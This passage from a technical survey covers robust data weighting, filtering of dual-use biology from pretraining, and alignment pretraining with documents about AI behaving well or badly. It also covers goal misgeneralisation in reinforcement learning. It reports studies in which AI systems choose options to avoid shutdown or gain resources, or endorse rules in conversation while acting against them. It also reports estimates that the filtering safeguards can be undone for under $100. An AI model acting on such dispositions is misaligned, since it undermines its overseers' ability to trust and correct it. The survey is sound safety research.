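where $\hat L_k$ is a running average of recent losses on source $k$, and $N_k$ counts how often the algorithm has sampled the source, with recent samples counting more. The second term grows when the algorithm neglects a source, so it eventually checks that source again. For convex losses, the average regret per step shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, which means that halving the guaranteed gap takes 16 times as many steps. The proof does not cover the loss functions of real language models.

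The experiments cover imitation of example answers (SFT), learning from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and GRPO, each with two to four data sources. The table shows accuracy on the worst source and average accuracy across sources. The SFT results use two public tests, one of mathematics and one of following instructions, in place of the sources. "Best alternative" is the highest worst-source accuracy among the other adaptive or fixed weightings tested.

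| Training and model | Worst: equal sampling | Worst: DUCB-OGD | Worst: best alternative | Average: equal sampling | Average: DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | 27.7% | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| SFT, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| DPO, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 81.9% |
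| GRPO on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | 21.7% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| GRPO on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

DUCB-OGD beat equal sampling on the worst source in all six cases, by 1 to 7 points, but lowered the average in three. The 7-point gain may represent only six more correct answers, since the worst-source scores for that case are all consistent with a category of 86 test questions. For the first DPO model, Zang and colleagues repeated the comparison three times and found a gain of 2.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0.

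In the two DPO cases, other methods did better than DUCB-OGD. One applies the excess-loss idea but needs more compute, because it trains a separate specialist model for each source and uses that model's loss as the baseline. The other fixes the weights in advance. It beat DUCB-OGD by almost 3 points on Llama3.2-3B but did worse than equal sampling on Qwen2.5-3B. Because DUCB-OGD uses raw losses, it could spend much of its training on a source that is merely hard to predict.

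### Testing a source that training left out

These experiments mostly measure how evenly a model performs across sources in its training data, so they mostly test robustness to subpopulation shift. To test domain generalisation, a researcher could learn weights for 21 of the Pile's sources, train on those and measure the loss on the remaining one. Xie and colleagues did not do this. DoReMi's weights were set without the five test tasks, but some of the questions in those tasks come from Wikipedia, a training source. Zang and colleagues tested their DPO and GRPO models on the sources used in training. Their two SFT tests came from other datasets, but these covered mathematics and instruction following, as did the training data.

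The closest pretraining experiment is a second comparison by Yuan and colleagues, which uses GitHub code and Enron emails as sources and web pages for validation. It is unclear from the description whether training excluded web pages altogether. If it did, the 13 test tasks were far from anything the models had trained on. ByDoRe averaged 38.4%, DoReMi 38.2%, hand-set weights 37.7% and RegMix 33.2%. DoReMi nearly matched ByDoRe without using the web pages to choose its weights, but it was only half a percentage point better than hand-set weights.

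Panaganti and colleagues post-trained models on mathematics and included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in their tests. Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy on GPQA by 1.6 to 5.3 points over GRPO, and Rollout-GDRO raised it by 1.1 to 3.0. The reinforcement learning data contained no science, so some of the benefit carried over to a new subject. But the base models' pretraining data almost certainly included science, so the questions did not come from an unseen domain.

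## Removing and adding documents before a language model is trained

A domain generalisation benchmark leaves one domain out of training and scores models on how well they perform on it. Developers who filter a hazardous topic out of pretraining data instead want the model to remain bad at that topic. Developers also add documents to influence how a model tends to behave.

This sort of curation can fail under two kinds of shift. The first is later fine-tuning, which anyone can do once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). The second is a shift to situations that the model's safety training did not cover.

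### Filtering out a topic

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested removal on text about dual-use biology, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage.
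2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, checks the rest and decides which to remove.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which made up 8% to 10% of the data. Models trained on filtered data went through some of the remaining documents twice, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

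Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on a public multiple-choice test of the topic, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the answers alone. In a second version of the test, models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, and they showed no noticeable loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

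The researchers then trained the models further on the removed topic, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Safeguards added after pretraining usually leave the knowledge in the network. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, which a little more fine-tuning can remove. A model trained on filtered data lacks the knowledge itself, so new training data has to supply every missing fact.

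An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this explanation. One of the safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal features whenever it processes text on the topic. When the researchers fine-tuned the protected models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the articles could not have taught the model the suppressed facts. The filtered models did not improve at all.

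Even so, further training can restore missing knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, and note that the documents and tests they used, together with related ones, cost over $200,000 to produce.

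Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about the removed topic when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A model with a search tool might find such passages itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using these passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood further training and supplied passages when both were used at once. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could take advantage of this limit by giving trusted users a version with access to a database of the removed material.

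### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter discards harmless text along with the harmful, and it misses short harmful passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model still reads the marked tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces the marked tokens, so the model does not read them either.

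Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown in compute. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute, the slowdown is tenfold. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. These factors are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a 19% higher loss.

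Both kinds of filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, in tests from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Of the two, token filtering did less damage to performance in biology for the same loss on medical text. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects.

Running the classifier takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, but when Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more of everything, though this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a topic from the few examples the filter misses.

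A model trained without text on a topic might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

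Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can refuse correctly just by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, the filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

### The same idea in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Some developers already leave viral data out of such models as a safeguard. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored by the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings.

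| Proteins tested | Gain in correlation from smallest to largest model, unfiltered | Same gain, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Scaling up the filtered model brought the full benefit on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, performance fell mostly on those groups. The models generalised poorly to groups they had not seen, and this kind of filtering depends on that weakness. It also means that a filter does little about groups it does not cover.

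Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. This cost more for larger models, but less than $80 even for the largest. Because most of the relevant sequences are public, limited data provides less protection here than it might for text. The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact trend with size is uncertain.

### Training against the removed documents

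A filter normally throws away what it removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents as negative examples. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the topic. The model trains on filtered data as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that makes the most clearly medical of the removed documents less likely. In its simplest form, this step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$$

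where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on the medical documents, $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, while this step adds it to raise the loss. The extra steps increase the total number by only 2%.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

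| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning, here a standard method of suppressing knowledge after pretraining, added little to filtering at any model size, whereas DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens.

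The figures for document filtering are also far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. A model can probably learn to predict medical articles well from little data, by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which a model can learn only by encountering them or something close to them. A low token count for predicting medical articles therefore does not show that the model has regained the missing knowledge.

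Suppression had little effect on general text. At 1 billion parameters, it raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token filtering. Starting suppression later made it harder to undo but increased the biology loss more. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting 60% of the way through pretraining raised the advantage over document filtering from 13.5-fold to 16-fold, and the increase in biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02.

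### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering works less well for controlling what a model tends to do. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies of filtering toxic and otherwise harmful text, in which safety training sometimes left filtered models easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They also tested models from one of these studies and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

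They suggest that the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour needs. A scientific fact may appear in only a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no particular fact, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but no experiment has compared the two cases directly with the same models and filter.

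O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the hazardous topic to the training data, hoping to make the models confidently wrong. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the topic. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

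Language models read a great deal about AI during pretraining, including stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seek power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way when it plays the part of an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters:

- The first trained on ordinary data, and was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with a new final stage of pretraining.
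- The second trained on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents.
- The third trained on ordinary data plus documents in which an AI makes a harmful choice.
- The fourth trained on ordinary data plus documents in which an AI faces similar temptations and chooses well.

Other language models wrote the added documents as news articles, research papers, stories and so on. These documents made up about 1% of the training data.

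The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned option always offers an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues report how often a model picks that option, averaged over eight prompt formats that include both orders of the answers. They generated documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503.

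After pretraining, every model received the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. For the post-trained scores in the table, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training, matched questions | Before, unmatched | After post-training, matched | After, unmatched |
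|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Harmful choices added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good choices added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned answers much more than removing discussion of AI did. Most of the benefit remained after post-training and another 730 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions. However, adding the examples lowered average accuracy on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45%.

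After post-training, the model trained on harmful choices gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. This fits the idea that a model learns to avoid bad behaviour more easily once it has seen examples of it. But when Tice and colleagues added the harmful documents only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained models did worse than the ordinary one, at about 42% on the matched questions.

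The good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data starts to behave badly in general. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

### When to add the documents

Tice and colleagues also varied when the model saw the good examples. Adding them throughout pretraining used about 5.5 billion tokens. The other two schedules used 500 million, spread either over midtraining (a stage of higher-quality data that made up the last 9% of pretraining) or over a short extra stage at the end. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers on the matched questions. "Assistant prompt" means the description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

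| Model | Throughout | Midtraining | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training, ordinary data | 9.2% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| After, ordinary data, no system prompt | 13.2% | 24.2% | 15.2% |
| After, ordinary data, assistant prompt | 9.3% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| After, filtered data, no system prompt | 15.6% | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| After, filtered data, assistant prompt | 7.3% | 12.6% | 12.4% |

Before post-training, adding the documents later gave better results. After post-training, adding them throughout usually worked best. A caption in the paper describes this pattern as consistent for the unmatched questions, but the accompanying figures contain an exception. With filtered data and no system prompt, adding the documents at the end gave 9.1% misaligned answers, while adding them throughout gave 12.8%. The matched questions show the same exception. Across both sets of questions and four kinds of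 prompt, adding documents throughout beat adding them at the end in 14 of 16 comparisons, though two of those differences were 0.2 percentage points or less.

The paper's summary also states that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit, which is true before post-training. After post-training, on ordinary data and matched questions, midtraining gave about four fifths of the full benefit with the assistant prompt but only half with no system prompt. Adding the same amount of text at the very end did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Each model was trained only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, a developer can probably get most of the benefit cheaply by adding documents to a finished base model.

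### Whether the answers predict conduct

These results measure which of two described actions a model picks, and they may reveal little about what it would do. The added documents covered the same scenarios as the matched questions, so those questions do not test an unseen domain. The unmatched questions are a better test, but the same language model wrote them, in the same format and about similar risks. Tice and colleagues found that adding fiction with kind and reliable AI characters instead helped far less, and they suggest that the similarity between the documents and the questions may explain most of the difference.

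OLMo-2, an open model of about the same size trained without special documents of this kind, also did well on this test. With the assistant prompt, it gave misaligned answers to 7.7% of the matched questions and 3.7% of the unmatched ones, slightly better than the model trained on good examples, though it was more capable overall. The gap between 33.5% and 9.3% may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

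The test does respond to real misbehaviour, since the models that Tice and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmful advice gave many more misaligned answers. But a test that detects severe misalignment can still miss a model that can give the approved answer but acts differently. The researchers did not test longer tasks with tools, which were beyond models of this size.

Studies of larger models have had mixed results, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about the principles it should follow improved its behaviour in new tasks where it acted on its own, and that the effect could last through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason, and they saw no clear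 improvement in realistic conversations and tasks. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but these were weaker when a model had to resist pressure.

Baines and colleagues ran experiments with models of up to 110 billion parameters. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. The documents were meant to resolve this ambiguity, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

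At first, when the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. Yet in conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking this model about its values would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

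The documents also had a limited effect on whether models followed rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. With examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

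Most of these results come from one training run per setting, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have more effective methods than the public ones used in the study. The kind of post-training also made a large difference. In a model with 26 billion parameters, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when post-training consisted of imitating the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning on the same task. When allowed to reason before answering, the model often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

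## Training against the wrong goal in new situations

In Baines and colleagues' trading task, the training examples fitted two motives equally well. The same ambiguity can arise in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn reward through its actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

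### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

The CoinRun agent stayed competent in new levels but used its competence to reach the wrong place, which is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a loss of competence, where the agent dies or gets stuck, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one would by accident. The reward function correctly rewarded only getting the coin, but going right earned just as much reward in training. "Go right" was therefore a proxy goal, the counterpart of a spurious feature.

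"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines the failure by comparing two probabilities of an agent's path $\tau$. The first, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$, is the path's probability if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The second, $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule of behaviour that need not serve any goal, averaged over such rules. A policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new situations is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

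In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to where the goal used to be, and 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

The definition also leaves open what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. For example, in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent that got the coin in 59.1% of levels with random placement. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's coins were simply in its way, even though its score might look like partial success.

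It can be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

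In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The training reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the training algorithm. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such preferences from an agent's training history by training agents to pursue one object, or two in succession, and then making them choose between objects.

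A little variety in training can be enough to prevent the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze experiment where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

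### Why average return overlooks rare situations

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed what happens when few training levels reveal the difference between the true goal and a proxy goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true-goal return more than a constant $C$ below the best possible. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there does not discourage pursuing the proxy.

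Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. In practice, standard training maximises average return only to within some $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. The paper's first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum in training, pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, and loses more than $\beta C$ of the achievable return there.

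For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that ignores the true goal in all of them loses at most 0.01 of average return. If every deployment level is distinguishing and $C=0.8$, the same policy loses more than 0.8. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, so training may not find it.

The proposed alternative is to minimise the worst expected regret. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets:

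$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return under the true goal. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

where $\Lambda$ ranges over all distributions of levels. This has the same form as DRO with the baselines that Słowik and Bottou recommend, except that the baseline is the best return in each level. An adversary, which is a program that selects training levels, looks for those with the highest regret. If the agent pursues the proxy, these will be distinguishing levels, however rare they were to begin with.

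The second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in deployment. This is because some policy acts optimally in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

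The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The policy can observe everything about the level. Otherwise, no single policy may be optimal in every level, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.
- The adversary finds the worst distribution. If it only comes close, the guarantee worsens in proportion to its error.
- The deployment levels belong to the set from which the adversary can choose.
- The reward function is correct in every level, including the rare ones.

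A designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but does need a simulator that can produce situations that reveal it and a reward function that is reliable in them. It is hard to make the reward function reliable there, because reward functions are most likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

### Why maximising the worst return can fail

Another rule, maximin, maximises the worst return and may seem simpler. The table compares the two rules for a mouse that earns a return of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze. In one of the three levels, walls block the way to the cheese.

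| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Return, cheese walled off | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every policy has a worst return of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Regret in the walled-off level is zero for all three, because no policy could have done better. The worst regret therefore depends on the levels where the choice of policy affects the return, and only the policy of going to the cheese has zero regret in all of them.

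The problem can arise even when no level is impossible. If the best achievable return in the hardest level were 0.2, a policy that got 0.2 in every level would satisfy maximin, even if it could have got 1 in some of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. In most settings, about 80% of the levels that a return-minimising adversary stored for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels generated with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even in ordinary levels.

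### Three grid worlds

The main experiments used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. The last column shows the approximate share at which agents given standard training began to pursue the true goal.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by standard training |
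|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so they had not simply lost competence.

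The researchers compared standard training with two methods that select levels by regret. Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples levels from the training distribution, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could produce varied copies of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

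Both methods have to estimate the best possible return in a level, and in practice they use the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact value with a search algorithm, which is feasible for small mazes but not for most real tasks.

When 1% of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method learned to find cheese away from the corner, while standard training did not. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust regret-based method overall.

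The main exception was keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the highest return so far underestimates the best achievable return. The level then appears to have low regret, and the adversary does not select it. This is a serious weakness because the best achievable return is usually unknown in complex tasks.

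Regret-based training also took about twice as long per run, but the extra time alone does not explain its advantage. In the dish environment, standard training with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually improved after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, standard training still performed worse at 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did at 200 million.

The dish environment was also built to encourage the failure, as the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When both appeared once, all methods were somewhat robust even with few distinguishing levels. The results therefore show that regret can overcome a bias towards a proxy, but not how strong such biases are in other systems.

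### Whether more data removes unreliable correlations

Large language models learn mostly from fixed collections of text, without an adversary that searches for revealing situations. According to a five-step argument from 2022, such a search may be necessary even with plenty of varied text, because ERM can leave a model causally confused, meaning that it mistakes a correlation for a cause.

First, the data leaves out some of the causes of what it describes. Suppose people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, but the data does not record the weather. Wearing shorts then helps to predict buying ice cream, and a model trained with ERM will use it.

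Second, more varied data does not fix this by itself. If $z$ is the weather, the best prediction from shorts alone is

$$P(\text{ice cream}\mid\text{shorts})=\sum_z P(\text{ice cream}\mid\text{shorts},z)\,P(z\mid\text{shorts})$$

Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy ones. In a city where 90% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, the best estimate of the chance of a purchase, given only that someone is wearing shorts, is 74%. In a city where only 10% of those days are sunny, it is 26%. ERM on equal amounts of data from both cities predicts 50%, which is wrong in each. Adding data from the second city moves the prediction towards 26%, which makes it worse for the first.

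Third, developers use models trained to predict text as agents that act. A correlation that is useful for prediction can be a bad basis for decisions. For example, ice cream sales are higher when more people wear shorts, but a shop that hands out free shorts will not sell more ice cream.

Fourth, an agent's own actions can create situations that were missing from the data. The agent may become incompetent if the correlation concerns ordinary facts, but it may competently pursue the wrong thing if its representation of its goal rests on the correlation.

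Fifth, later fine-tuning may not correct the problem. Those who made the argument regarded this as the most important and most uncertain step.

One reply is that a large network can infer what is not explicit in the data. A language model's input includes more than the word "shorts", and a mention of sunscreen or the city may reveal the weather. This weakens the second step considerably, since the ice cream example works only if the input contains no such clues. The counter-reply is that without labelled domains or experiments, nothing guarantees that the model will infer the right hidden cause.

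Another reply is that text contains many explicit statements about causes, and people also learn most of their science from books. A related suggestion is that a larger model might learn the correct causal account because it explains many correlations at once, which could make it the simplest account of the data. But ERM does not penalise a model for using a spurious correlation that still lowers the loss, so the model could learn the causal account and keep using the spurious correlation too.

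In 2022, sceptics doubted that scale would make such reasoning robust, while others pointed to GPT-3's success on mathematical word problems. AI systems have since proved major open problems in mathematics, so the sceptics' argument now looks wrong as a forecast of limited capability. It is better supported as a warning that a capable model can still rely on the wrong cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found vision-language models doing this, and fine-tuning itself gave OLMo-2 a new shortcut.

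The evidence on the fifth step is mixed. Last-layer retraining and the fine-tuning in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* both reduced errors from misleading cues, but both required someone to supply examples in which the cue did not predict the right answer.

### Training models that disagree

If the training data fits several rules, a developer can learn more than one and choose between them later. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, present a method called DivDis that does this in two stages:

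1. Train a network with several final layers, called heads. Each head has to fit the labelled training data, but their predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting should be statistically independent.
2. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, label a few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The label of a single image of a cow in the desert then shows which head to keep. The method trains the heads to make independent predictions rather than to disagree completely, because a second head could reverse every answer of the first while using the same feature.

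Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose labelled training data had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained without any pressure to differ. With four labels from the new setting, it beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On the ordinary CelebA benchmark, with each method tuned for worst-group accuracy, DivDis scored 55.0% and JTT scored 81.1%.

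The unlabelled images for the Waterbirds test came from the original validation set, which contains the missing combinations. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed how much such methods depend on their unlabelled images. DivDis worked best when the spurious feature matched the correct label in half of the unlabelled examples, because two independent yes-or-no answers agree about half the time. D-BAT, a method that pushes for disagreement on every example, worked best when the spurious feature never matched the correct label. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the unlabelled examples differed from its best case.

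If the spurious feature matches the label throughout the unlabelled data, disagreement on that data cannot distinguish the two rules. Using the second-best network or pretraining method instead of the best lowered performance by up to another 20 points, and learning more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. This weakens the case for training many candidates and trusting that the right one will be among them.

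Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to goals. They call this concept extrapolation: extending concepts learned in training to new environments. Their algorithm, ACE, received recordings but no rewards from 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. It compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one example image for each.

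| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always goes right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
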